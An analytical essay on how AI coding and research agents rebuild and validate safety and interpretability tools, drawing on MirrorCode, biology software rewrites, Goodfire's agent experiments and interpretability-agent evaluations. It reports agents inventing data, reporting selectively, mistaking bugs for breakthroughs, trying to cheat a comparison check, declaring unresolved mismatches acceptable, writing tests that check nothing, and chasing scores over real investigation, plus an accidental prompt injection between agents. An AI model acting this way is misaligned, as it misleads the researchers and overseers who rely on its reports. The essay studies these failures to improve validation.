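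Brooks also gives the rebuilders an argument. He thought clients could not completely specify a modern program until they had built and tried some versions of it, so he recommended rapid prototyping as one of the few techniques that reduce the essential difficulty of software. If a prototype takes an afternoon, a team that doesn't know what to read inside a Mamba model can try five arrangements of hooks and keep the most useful one. Failed designs used to waste a lot of time, and experienced designers were valuable partly because they avoided them.

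This works only when trying a design shows whether it is good. A researcher will notice a clumsy interface within a day, if they try it at all, as Coordinal's founder found when showing the application to a friend. Wrong attributions are harder to notice, and someone could use a tool for months without realizing it produces them.

Naur also partly supports rebuilding. He thought that a new team could not recover a dead program's theory from its documents, and that it would usually do better to discard the old code and solve the problem again, with no more work and possibly less. He warned that building in flexibility takes a lot of work and helps only if the expected change happens. Goedecke thinks the advice to rewrite is overstated for large programs. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) suggests applying the advice to single components or modules.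 It also distinguishes learning an unfamiliar codebase, which programmers do all the time, from recovering its makers' original thinking, which they cannot do from the code.

But Naur wanted a new team to rewrite the program so that the team would understand it. If an agent rewrites it and nobody studies the result, the new program is dead in Naur's sense as soon as it is finished.

### Research has no test suite

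The claim about validation doesn't depend on whether agents understand programs. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability, the company's main line of research. It distinguishes agents that develop software from agents that run experiments. A developer agent can run the tests and keep editing until they pass. An experimenter agent has no such signal, so it has to judge whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or that it should try again, and whether a very good result is a discovery or a mistake. Researchers learn to make these judgments from experience. Goodfire found that its agents lacked this skill and erred towards optimism.

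The agents took shortcuts. For example, an agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent the data and plot the trend it expected to find.

The agents also reported selectively, which Goodfire compares to p-hacking, the practice of choosing whichever analysis makes a result look real. An agent might build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Or it might present an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. On a yes-or-no task where half the cases are positive, tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

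Finally, the agents mistook bugs for breakthroughs, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing. An error in the code produces 100% accuracy, and the agent reports a remarkable finding instead of looking for the error.

Any of these could spoil the validation of a safety tool. If an agent is testing whether a new detector catches deceptive answers, a bug that leaks the correct labels will make the detector look perfect. Researchers can also mistake a bug's effects for the model's own behavior. In *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, Liu gives the example of an experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. If a bug sets every reward to zero, the model responds at random, and a reviewer may conclude that it is refusing to cheat. Liu argues this without data on how often it happens, but Dumas reported actual silent errors in Llama and Qwen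 experiments.

Goodfire's main remedy is to have other agents act as critics. One critic reads a finished experiment and points out errors and weak methods. Another watches the experiment as it runs and intervenes if it notices a shortcut. Researchers can also discuss a session with a model from a different company, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcript. Goodfire gives examples of critics at work but doesn't report how often they catch errors. Critics also have no test suite, so they are presumably better at spotting invented data than at spotting a plausible method that measures the wrong thing.

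Goodfire expects many of these failures to disappear as models become more capable, and the models it used are already more than a year old. Better judgement would make an agent's reports more reliable, but an outsider would still have no automatic way to confirm that a particular report was right. Validation could therefore still be scarce even if the failures disappear.

The rebuilders' best reply is that people can often build the missing check. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another. Dix had heard people dismiss this because the AI could compare its work with the old version. He thinks they are underrating it, and that AI can produce highly complex software for anyone who can build a verification system and give proper direction. TransformerLens' comparison with Hugging Face is such a system for the part of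 the library that reproduces a model's numbers. Goodfire also suggests having several agents work on the same open question and treating agreement between them as replication, although agents that run on the same model may share the same mistake.

One of Goodfire's successes shows how much it helps to have a known answer to check against. The company asked its agent Scribe to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and Scribe picked out one that responds to ribosomal RNA. Goodfire could recognise this as a good answer because its researchers, with the Arc Institute, had already found the same feature and published it. If the feature had been new, somebody would have had to establish that it was real.

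### Validation debt

When agents produce work faster than people can review it, unchecked work piles up as *validation debt*. Goodfire distinguishes deep debt from shallow debt. Developer agents can create deep debt by building whole applications that are too complex for the people in charge to understand. Those people then need agents to fix or extend the code, which makes it even harder to follow. Unreviewed experiments create shallow debt, because researchers can leave them unread and carry on with related questions.

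When agents rewrite a safety tool, they can create both forms of debt at once. The library itself is an application that its maintainers may not understand. Its output consists of experimental results, which researchers sometimes have to read. Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from an adapter that nobody checked, and another team uses its features to build a detector. The debt is then no longer shallow, because an error in the adapter affects both the autoencoder and the detector.

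Making code easier to write can increase the total work. If rewriting is easy, a team will rewrite more often, and each rewrite adds another $r_v\,v$ of validation. Over several rewrites, validation could take more work than it would have for one durable tool, even if every rewrite saves programming time. Goodfire already regards human checking as the main limit on how many agent experiments it can run.

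A rebuilder might point out that deep debt doesn't matter for repairs if the team will replace the library at the next change of architecture, since nobody will need to maintain it. But published results often outlive the tool that produced them, and someone checking them may have to understand code that the team has already thrown away.

### Trust

The claim about trust is that a good tool is not enough, since most people who act on its output cannot check it themselves. A regulator who reads an evaluation score, or a researcher who installs a library, may instead rely on the tool because many people have used it for years and reported its errors, or because a named person or institution will answer for it. A rewritten tool may be better and still have no such record. Naur wanted programmers to have permanent positions and a professional standing like that of engineers and lawyers, because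 he saw them as responsible for what their programs do. When an agent writes the code, nobody has that responsibility unless a person takes it on.

The rebuilders can answer that users may always have trusted the interface they know, a public set of tests, or the organisation that publishes the tool, rather than the code itself. These three can all stay the same while the code changes, as they largely did when people rewrote TransformerLens.

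## What a rewrite costs when there is something to check it against

Public tests have one advantage over a familiar interface or a trusted name: a coding agent can run them without supervision, hundreds of times if needed. Tests are one kind of *reference*, meaning anything a team can check a rewrite against. Other kinds include the old program's output, a file format and a published result. A good reference lowers $r_v$, the fraction of the validation work that a rebuild has to repeat, because much of the checking becomes as automatic as the coding. The best evidence that rebuilding is cheap comes from projects that had an exact reference. People had to do more of the work themselves when the reference was vaguer.

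### Copying a program that still runs

The clearest example is *MirrorCode*, a June 2026 benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The model can run the original on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access.

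If $O(x)$ is the original program's output for an input $x$, and $N(x)$ is the new program's output, the model solves the task only if

$$N(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for every test input } x,$$

character for character. Each program has hundreds to thousands of test inputs. The model never sees 34% of them, on average, so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. The scoring runs in a separate sandbox that has no copy of the original, which stops the new program from simply calling the old one. Epoch AI also ran a trial in which it told agents outright to cheat, and none succeeded.

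Epoch AI highlights the example of gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $75 to $150 an hour, that would cost $6,000 to $102,000, so for this one program $k$, the factor by which agents cut the cost of code, would be roughly 24 to 400. Nobody has tested the estimate of human time, and the $251 doesn't include the work of assembling the tests. Even the best rebuilt versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a niche command for changing date annotations, so strictly speaking they did not solve the task.

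Across all the programs, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes a tally from the benchmark's paper in which at least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, the best run scored above 99% for another four, and no run scored that high for the last four. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus, but the numbers he quotes are Epoch AI's and METR's.

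The Decoder reported that every model failed on all of the largest programs, but according to the paper, as Clark quotes it, Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented one of them, pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. "Successfully" may include near-perfect versions, as it does for gotree. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

These scores are already old. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's current leaderboard is harder. It drops the small programs and requires the other 15 in two programming languages each, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%.

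The target programs are open source, and the originals were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. It would also help a real team's agents rewrite a public library such as TransformerLens, but not a company's private monitoring tool.

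A reader's comment under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raises a different problem, that the target programs are mostly collections of separate functions with little architecture connecting them, so an agent can rebuild them one piece at a time. Gotree, with its 40 commands, fits that description, and so do the adapters in TransformerLens, one for each model architecture. A system that records activations from a model spread over hundreds of chips doesn't, because changing how it stores data can affect speed and memory use everywhere else. MirrorCode is therefore weaker evidence about that kind of tool.

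### A month without a check

MirrorCode's agents always had the original to compare with. The developer Maurice Heumann had Claude and Codex agents work without that comparison when he tried to recover the source code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 from the compiled program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes the first month's code as extremely readable but wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic, left some out, and made unnecessary design changes, one of which made a simple lookup orders of magnitude slower.

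Heumann had a reviewer agent, but it had no objective standard for accepting or rejecting a function. It also read the comments in which the other agents justified their changes. Heumann says these comments worked like an accidental prompt injection, which is text that diverts a model from its instructions. His team eventually deleted every comment from the code. Trying to rescue the first four weeks of work took longer than starting again would have.

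The team then wrote a script that compiles each rebuilt function with the compiler the game's makers used and compares the result with the original, byte by byte, ignoring harmless differences in memory addresses. The agents first tried to cheat this check. After three months the rebuilt game had 99% of the original's functions, and 83% matched. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 to $250,000 at the price for outside developers, or about €1,200 through the flat-rate subscriptions.

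This is one developer's account, and he also changed other things, including the instructions and the number of agents. Still, few accounts show similar agents working on the same program first without a check and then with one. The reviewer agent's failure is also evidence against Goodfire's plan to have agents criticise each other's experiments.

### Changing the framework under a scientific tool

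Research software usually can't be checked against as exact a reference as a compiled game can. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects, nearly all in biology, in which scientists used agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite their tools. Both coordinators of the report work at OpenAI, which sells the coding agent Codex. The contributors wrote up their own projects after finishing them, and Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce every result. People whose rewrites failed had less reason to contribute, so we can't use the eight cases to estimate how often such projects succeed. They are more useful for learning what the work involved, and the contributors are frank about what went wrong.

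Of the eight, MHCflurry's case most resembles what happens when AI developers change the software that safety tools depend on. MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system's T cells, and cancer researchers use it to look for vaccine targets. It ran on TensorFlow, a framework for building neural networks. TensorFlow changed so often that the maintainers stopped keeping up with new releases, and the wider field moved to a rival framework, PyTorch. Several attempts to move MHCflurry to PyTorch failed. In early 2025 one maintainer spent a week with an early coding agent, ported a single component in about 200 commits and gave up. He now thinks the job was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or its OpenAI equivalent.

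The successful attempt ran from late January to mid-March 2026. Claude Code and Codex changed nearly 10,000 lines across roughly 130 files. One agent wrote while the other reviewed, and they swapped roles when the work stalled. The maintainers made sure the new code could load the old trained weights unchanged, so they could run the same inputs through both versions and compare the predictions directly. They did this for 315 combinations of a protein fragment and a variant of the gene that displays it. The difference between the old and new predictions had to be small, both in absolute terms and relative to the old prediction.

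Most of the trouble came from networks that looked the same in both frameworks but weren't. For instance, one framework might treat the edges of an input differently by default, which would shift the predictions slightly. Agents were good at the mechanical work of translating commands from one framework to the other across dozens of files, but they left subtle errors throughout. Agent reviews did not always help, because they could lead the writing agent to add unnecessary code with new errors in it. The maintainers say it took a lot of human questioning to make the two versions match.

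The old predictions were still the right targets for the new code, because TensorFlow had changed but the immune system had not. Some changes in AI are similar. When Hugging Face changed what its Llama and Qwen layers return, the models still computed the same things, so anyone with activations saved from the previous version could have compared them with the new ones. When a company releases a model with a new architecture, there are no old activations to compare against.

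### The last few per cent

In two of the other projects, much of the work came after the code first ran. The program STAR matches fragments of RNA to their places in a genome. Many laboratories depend on it, but its active maintenance appears to have stopped. Volunteers and researchers used Claude Code to rewrite its more than 20,000 lines in Rust as rustar-aligner. The agents reached about 90% agreement with STAR and then got stuck. Several bugs interacted, so fixing any one made some test results worse, and the agents would undo their own fixes.

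The group got past this by letting the agent edit STAR as well. The agent added debugging output to both programs, traced single RNA fragments through each, and found the step where the programs diverged. The group also had to accept worse test results for a while. One bug was a `>=` where STAR has `>`, which only occasionally made a difference and was nearly invisible in the output.

On 10,000 fragments of yeast RNA, the finished program agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones, after allowing for cases where STAR itself chooses at random. That is very close, but the sample is small. One dataset elsewhere in the report has about 186 million reads, and about 220,000 of them would differ if the paired-read rate of disagreement held there. Comparing reads one by one also missed some problems. When the group ran the new program inside a standard RNA analysis pipeline,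 they found that a constant error in one field doubled the reported average quality and that missing fields spoiled another program's estimates of gene activity.

The other project, RustQC, combined 15 separate quality-control tools from that pipeline into one program. On the dataset of 186 million reads, it produced numerically equivalent output in 14 minutes 54 seconds, while the originals took 15 hours 34 minutes when run one after another. Philip Ewels, who led the project, checked the program by comparing outputs and did not read the code line by line. He started with one tool at a time and ended by running the whole pipeline with the old tools and again with the new one. The first version took days, and getting it to match the originals took another month of close supervision. Many edge cases appeared only with large, real datasets.

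If writing the code took one week and the matching took four, agents that wrote the code instantly would have shortened the project by a fifth. Li and colleagues report that contributors often found this "last mile" of matching took the most work. A 14-hour run on gotree and a five-week project can both fairly be called cheap rebuilding, since Epoch AI and METR had built the tests before the run began, while Ewels had to build his as he went.

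In seven of the eight projects, people spent their effort on similar things. They chose the datasets, decided how closely the results had to match, and worked out whether each mismatch was a bug in the new program, a quirk of the old one or a fault in the test. Faulty tests matter because agents often wrote the tests too. In HelixForge, a tool that plants known mutations in real DNA data, an early check raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents responded by changing correct code.

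The eighth project, HI.SIM, sped up a program that simulates DNA sequencing, with almost no human input. After the first prompt, the agent built its own benchmarks and its own check that the new output matched the old byte for byte. Running time fell by about 31%. The agent probably needed so little help only because the changes were small and the old output was a perfect reference.

### Why the agents' own reports were no help

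Contributors could not rely on an agent's claim that it had finished. Ewels found that his agents almost always knew about the remaining differences from the original. They drifted from the instructions to try to complete the task, and declared the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". He therefore used an outside test that the agents did not control, and told them to make unsupported features fail with an error instead of returning a wrong answer.

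James Ferguson, who worked on the STAR rewrite, had a worse experience with svb, a library for compressing raw DNA-sequencing signals. The agent kept replacing the correct method with a simpler, wrong one, and wrote plausible-looking tests that passed but checked nothing useful. Ferguson caught this by reading the code at every step. A safety team that asks an agent to rewrite both a tool and its test suite could get the same problems, and the passing tests would make them harder to notice.

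These reports cover models from late 2025 to mid-2026, and agents may report their results more candidly now. The MHCflurry attempts, made a year apart, show how fast coding ability improved. But an agent that uses its own check to decide when it is done will stop too early whenever that check is weaker than the real requirement, so early stopping depends on the check as well as on the model.

### When the reference is a format or a paper

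A published format is nearly as good as an old program for checking a rewrite, for the parts it covers. Svb had to read and write data in an existing compression format, so Ferguson could encode data with the established library and decode it with svb, and the other way round. Any mismatch was an error. Svb ended up 1.7 to 2.9 times faster than the established library. Parts of safety tooling have formats like this. An evaluation harness stores its logs in a defined structure, so a rewritten harness can be tested on whether it reads the old logs correctly.

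A format specifies how data should look but not whether they are correct. A scientific paper does report results, but its description of the method usually leaves out many small decisions that affect the numbers. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, the best agent in the standard setup, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, and OpenAI's o1 reached 26% with a different agent program and 36 hours instead of 12.

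Those scores are out of date, and current models would do far better. The effort of marking is more relevant to rebuilding. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to write more than 8,300 checks, or over 400 for each paper. Human experts needed dozens of hours to mark one attempt, so OpenAI had a model do it. Its o3-mini model agreed with human judgement 83% of the time and cost $66 a paper. An agent can use a paper as a reference only after somebody who understands the paper has turned it into checks.

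Newer agents can rebuild some published tools from very little information. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether agents could rebuild AI tools for biology, giving them the full paper in half of the attempts and only the abstract in the other half. They did well enough with the abstract that they may already have known the tools. A model reviewed all 72 attempts and found clear signs of recall in 7 and possible signs in another 17. Of those 24 attempts, 17 were on PMPNN, a well-known program for designing proteins. The agents copied little of the original code, though. Average overlap was highest, at 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 working from the PMPNN abstract, and it never went above 0.3% for one of the other tools.

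An agent may rebuild a famous method partly from memory, which is not a problem for a team that only wants the tool back. Memory is less help after a paradigm shift, because the team then needs a version for models newer than the original paper.

For kuva, a library that draws scientific charts, Ferguson had no reference for checking whether a chart was readable. Agents would report that a chart looked right when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong. He and his agents have written more than 900 tests that each draw a chart, and a person looks at every chart before a release. For the statistical package bayesm, the team had a reference for only part of the work. Its agents first copied existing methods, which the team could compare with the old package. They then added new methods, whose results looked plausible but were defective. The team found the defects by running the methods on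 simulated data where they knew the true answer. Interpretability researchers can sometimes create known answers too, though open-ended research by agents raises further problems.

### An exact copy keeps the old mistakes

When the old tool has errors, a rewrite should not aim to match it. HelixForge replaced BamSurgeon, a program scientists use to make test data for software that detects mutations. BamSurgeon inserts a mutation into real sequencing data, then works out again where each edited piece belongs in the genome. That second step leaves a pattern in the quality scores that marks nearly all the edited pieces, so a detection program could in principle learn to spot the pattern instead of the mutation. HelixForge omits that step, and the pattern almost disappears. The average error in matching each mutation's intended frequency also fell from 0.076 to 0.034.

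An agent whose only goal was to match BamSurgeon would have reproduced the pattern. The makers used BamSurgeon as a baseline, decided which of its properties to keep, and relied on geneticists to judge whether the output looked real. A safety test that models can recognise as a test has a similar defect, which a perfect rewrite of its code would preserve.

### Who looks after the new version

Who maintains a rewrite once it works is still an open question. Li and colleagues worry that easy rewriting will leave a field with several near-identical versions of each tool, and that users and reviewers will be so divided among them that no version gets checked well enough for serious use. Ewels thinks his field has not solved this problem. He and his colleagues published a set of principles for AI-assisted rewrites, and he reports receiving hundreds of comments on them.

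The projects dealt with it in different ways. MHCflurry's own maintainers did the migration and released it as the next version, so users did not have to choose between two programs. The group rewriting STAR had no active project to return its code to, so it gave the new program to scverse, a consortium of biology software developers, before the program had come close to matching STAR. Several more people have since joined as maintainers. FastQC's author did not want a Rust rewrite to replace his Java program, which is another quality-control tool. Ewels had already written a Rust version that ran three times faster, and he used what he had learned from it to make the same gain in the Java original.

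The argument over durable tools tends to leave out the kind of rebuilding that happened with FastQC. The rewrite was a cheap experiment that benefited the old program, its users and its maintainer. A safety group could do the same with an established harness by having agents rewrite a slow component from scratch, comparing the two versions and sending the maintainers a patch.

Ferguson's group has a rule against building anything, with or without agents, that its makers aren't prepared to support. The rule is hard to keep for research teams whose funding ends after a year, and those teams are the most tempted by a quick rewrite.

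### Which safety tools have a reference after a shift

The biology projects mostly kept the question and changed the software. For safety tools it depends on the tool and on the shift.

| Tool and what changed | What a team can check a rewrite against | What that leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability library; the software underneath it changed | Activations that the old version gave for the same models | Errors that the old version also had |
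| Interpretability library; a new architecture made of familiar parts | The new model's own output | Whether each hook reads the right quantity for the analysis |
| Evaluation harness; new code, same tests | The old harness's scores on saved transcripts | Whether the tests still measure the danger |
| Sparse autoencoder; a new model | The rebuilding error and the number of active features | Whether the features match concepts that the model uses |
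| Interpretability library; a model with no attention step | The model's own output | What researchers should read inside it |
| Chat safety test; models now act as agents | Nothing, because the old scores describe a different behaviour | Everything that matters |

In the top row, rebuilding should be about as cheap as it was for MHCflurry if the old version still runs, but often it doesn't. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in the statistical language R, 74% of which failed the first time researchers ran them on a clean machine. A team that throws away an old tool, or lets it decay, also loses the best check on its replacement. Saving the tool's outputs on a few standard inputs would preserve much of that check for very little money.

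The harness in the third row needs some care, because language models answer differently each time. Suppose that a model passes half of 200 tasks, and a team runs it once in the old harness and once in the new. Even if the two harnesses are equivalent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05,$$

or five percentage points, so a bug that costs three points would be easy to miss. If the team scores the same saved transcripts with both versions, that noise goes away, and any difference comes from the scoring code or from a scorer that itself uses a model. This tests only the scoring. To test the part that runs a model's actions, the team would have to replay the recorded tool calls and compare the state of the sandbox after each one.

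An adapter for a new architecture, in the second row, is the safety tool most like a MirrorCode task, because its output can be checked against the original model's. That may be why TransformerLens could add so many adapters in one batch with an agent's help. This check is also the easiest in the table to overrate, because a hook can read the wrong quantity without changing the model's output.

Agents can write the training code for the sparse autoencoder and confirm that the loss goes down. The loss works as a reference because a worse autoencoder will usually score worse on its two terms, reconstruction error and sparsity. Neither term measures whether the features are useful for what people want to do with them. Cheaper code also doesn't reduce the computing bill.

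An agent could, in an afternoon, turn a list of harmful chat requests into tasks that use tools, then run the new test, find that everything works and report success. Heumann's agents were in the same position for their first month, but he still had his original program when he decided to compare the two.

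## Whether agents can check an interpretability tool that has no predecessor

Interpretability researchers working on a new architecture are in the same position as Heumann's agents during their first month, except that they have no original program to go back to. A team might have a library of labelled features for last year's transformer, while this year's model is a Mamba-type model with no attention step. The old features describe only the old model, so the team can't use them as correct answers when checking a tool rebuilt for the new one. If the rebuilt tool finds no counterpart to an old feature, the tool may have a bug, or the new model may not represent that concept. If it does find one, the match may be real, or the agent writing the labels may have expected it and read it into the data.

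MHCflurry's maintainers could treat any large gap between old and new predictions as a fault in the new code. But when both the interpretability tool and the model are unfamiliar, comparing old features with new ones can't show whether a difference comes from the tool or the model. Researchers tried several other checks in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of that work was on transformers, which people had already studied for years, so the results probably overstate how well agents would do on an unfamiliar architecture.

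### Agreement with human explanations

One way to test an agent that explains models is to give it something people have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this with circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that does one job. It consists mostly of attention heads, each of which determines which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 handles sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Anna".

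An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components from each of six published circuit analyses. For each component, it wrote a few hypotheses, ran experiments with standard tools built on TransformerLens, revised its hypotheses, and described what the component does. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its answers were fairly close to the published ones, as were those of a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed batch of results and asked for an explanation in one pass.

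The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, partly because the published answers can be wrong. An earlier study had described one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the earlier study would have penalized it for noticing the discrepancy.

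Claude also knew some of the answers already. When asked directly, with no experiments, it listed the heads in the name-completing circuit by layer and number and explained what each one does. During the real runs it never said it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some components wrong, so a reader of the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect it was relying on memory. On another task it guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

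To see how much memory mattered, they corrupted the evidence. The agent received a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result},$$

and they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy hardly moved until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, and then it dropped a lot. The drop is good evidence that Claude was using the experiments. The flat stretch is ambiguous, because Claude may have been relying on memory or may have seen the pattern through the noise.

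A team working on a new architecture needn't worry much about memorised answers, since nobody has published any. But then it has no human explanations to score against either. The metric that Haklay and colleagues propose avoids them altogether. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change what the model predicts. Some of a head's weights decide where it reads (KQ) and others decide what it copies (OV). They swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical:

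$$\operatorname{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right).$$

They then scored each grouping with a standard measure, the silhouette. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Tight, well-separated groups score near 1, and a negative score means heads are closer to another group than to their own.

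On the five scored tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 depending on the task, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average was better than random and worse than the human grouping on every task, though its best run sometimes scored higher than the human grouping. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the human ones.

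This metric would be useful for a rebuild because it needs only the model. But it tests the groups and doesn't test their descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly, and get the same score as if the descriptions were right. It also needs heads to swap, so in a Mamba-type model somebody would first have to decide which parts are comparable, which is already a judgement about how the model works. Haklay and colleagues call the metric a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

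### Scores for feature labels

Sparse autoencoders have an automatic check that doesn't depend on human answers. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for it. Another model sees only the label and predicts which sentences activate the feature (detection) or which tokens do (fuzzing). If it predicts well, the label counts as good. Delphi, a free library from the research group EleutherAI, runs this check, and a team could use it on a new architecture as soon as they had an autoencoder for it.

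In a project for the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of one Gemma Scope autoencoder and judged 19 (38%) to be faulty. Seven labels put the boundary of the feature in the wrong place, and seven described the input text when the feature seemed to predict the next token. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels described a feature as detecting short substrings, when it responded to tokens ending in "u".

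They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write test sentences, look for counterexamples and turn a feature up or down inside the model to see what changed. On the 27 features they scored for every method, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human interpretability experts, who had similar tools, averaged 67.6% and won on one feature.

The experts' labels explain much of this. A feature's strongest activations often seem to follow a simple pattern, but they are a tiny part of the total. People who looked at the rest wrote longer, more qualified labels, which the scoring model had trouble applying. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. For another, the expert correctly noticed that the feature predicts upcoming words about applications and scored 55%,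 while Delphi described the input and scored 85.5%.

The agent favored work that raised its score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. It rarely turned features up or down, although that was the best way to catch the next-token features, because the result didn't improve its score. In one run it reworded a label 45 times to try for a 2% gain, without investigating further.

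Parkhamchuk and Payne take the scores as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, since many features may have no clean one-sentence meaning. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, is at least as likely to be the limit. It seems to have measured how easily a small model can apply a label, so a rebuilt tool could get a high average with labels that a careful reader would reject.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its agent rewrites a label up to four times, tests each version on new prompts, and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A rewritten label ranked first for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four rewrites and one original, a random ranking would put a rewrite first 80% of the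 time, so the Gemini and Claude figures are close to chance and the GPT-4o mini figure is below it. Runs that stopped early produced fewer rewrites, which lowers the chance rate, so the agent did slightly better than this comparison suggests. Some individual rewrites were clearly better than the original. For example, the agent changed a label about technical troubleshooting to one about informal French in troubleshooting texts, and the French was the main thing driving the feature.

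### Planted behaviours and natural ones

When researchers have no known answer to check a tool against, they can create one by training a model to keep a secret word or pursue a hidden objective. They then test whether the tool helps an agent discover the secret or objective. Several new tools do well on these tests, including the *activation oracle*, a model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations.

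Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether the same tools help with behaviours that nobody planted. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, picks out odd behaviour, and has an agent edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names probably caused it.

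The study turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. The claim counted as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. Other versions of the agent could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words. None of these versions did better than the one that only read the transcript, on either of the two models tested. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and a night of automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5 didn't help. Barez and colleagues cite this study when they write that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains.

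Karvonen and colleagues think planted secrets are easier to find because they appear in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, so an agent can look for what doesn't fit. The cause of a natural behaviour is already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. For the natural-language autoencoder, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

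The researchers acknowledge limits to their study. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit, and the tools matter most where that is impossible. For instance, Anthropic has used such tools to investigate whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, and nobody knows the true answer. The researchers also allowed only tools that read activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore only weak evidence about interventions. It does weaken the inference that a tool explains the model because it finds planted secrets.

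Planted secrets are still a good way to expose faults in the tool. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes something close to the rebuild in question, the first activation oracle for a model with hybrid attention. The model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the work required changes to the training code. The test set included forty models built from Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-27B, each with a planted secret word that made it possible to tell when the oracle's answer was wrong. On Qwen3.6-27B, one confidence score was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. A score based on the probabilities the oracle gave to five fixed labels worked better.

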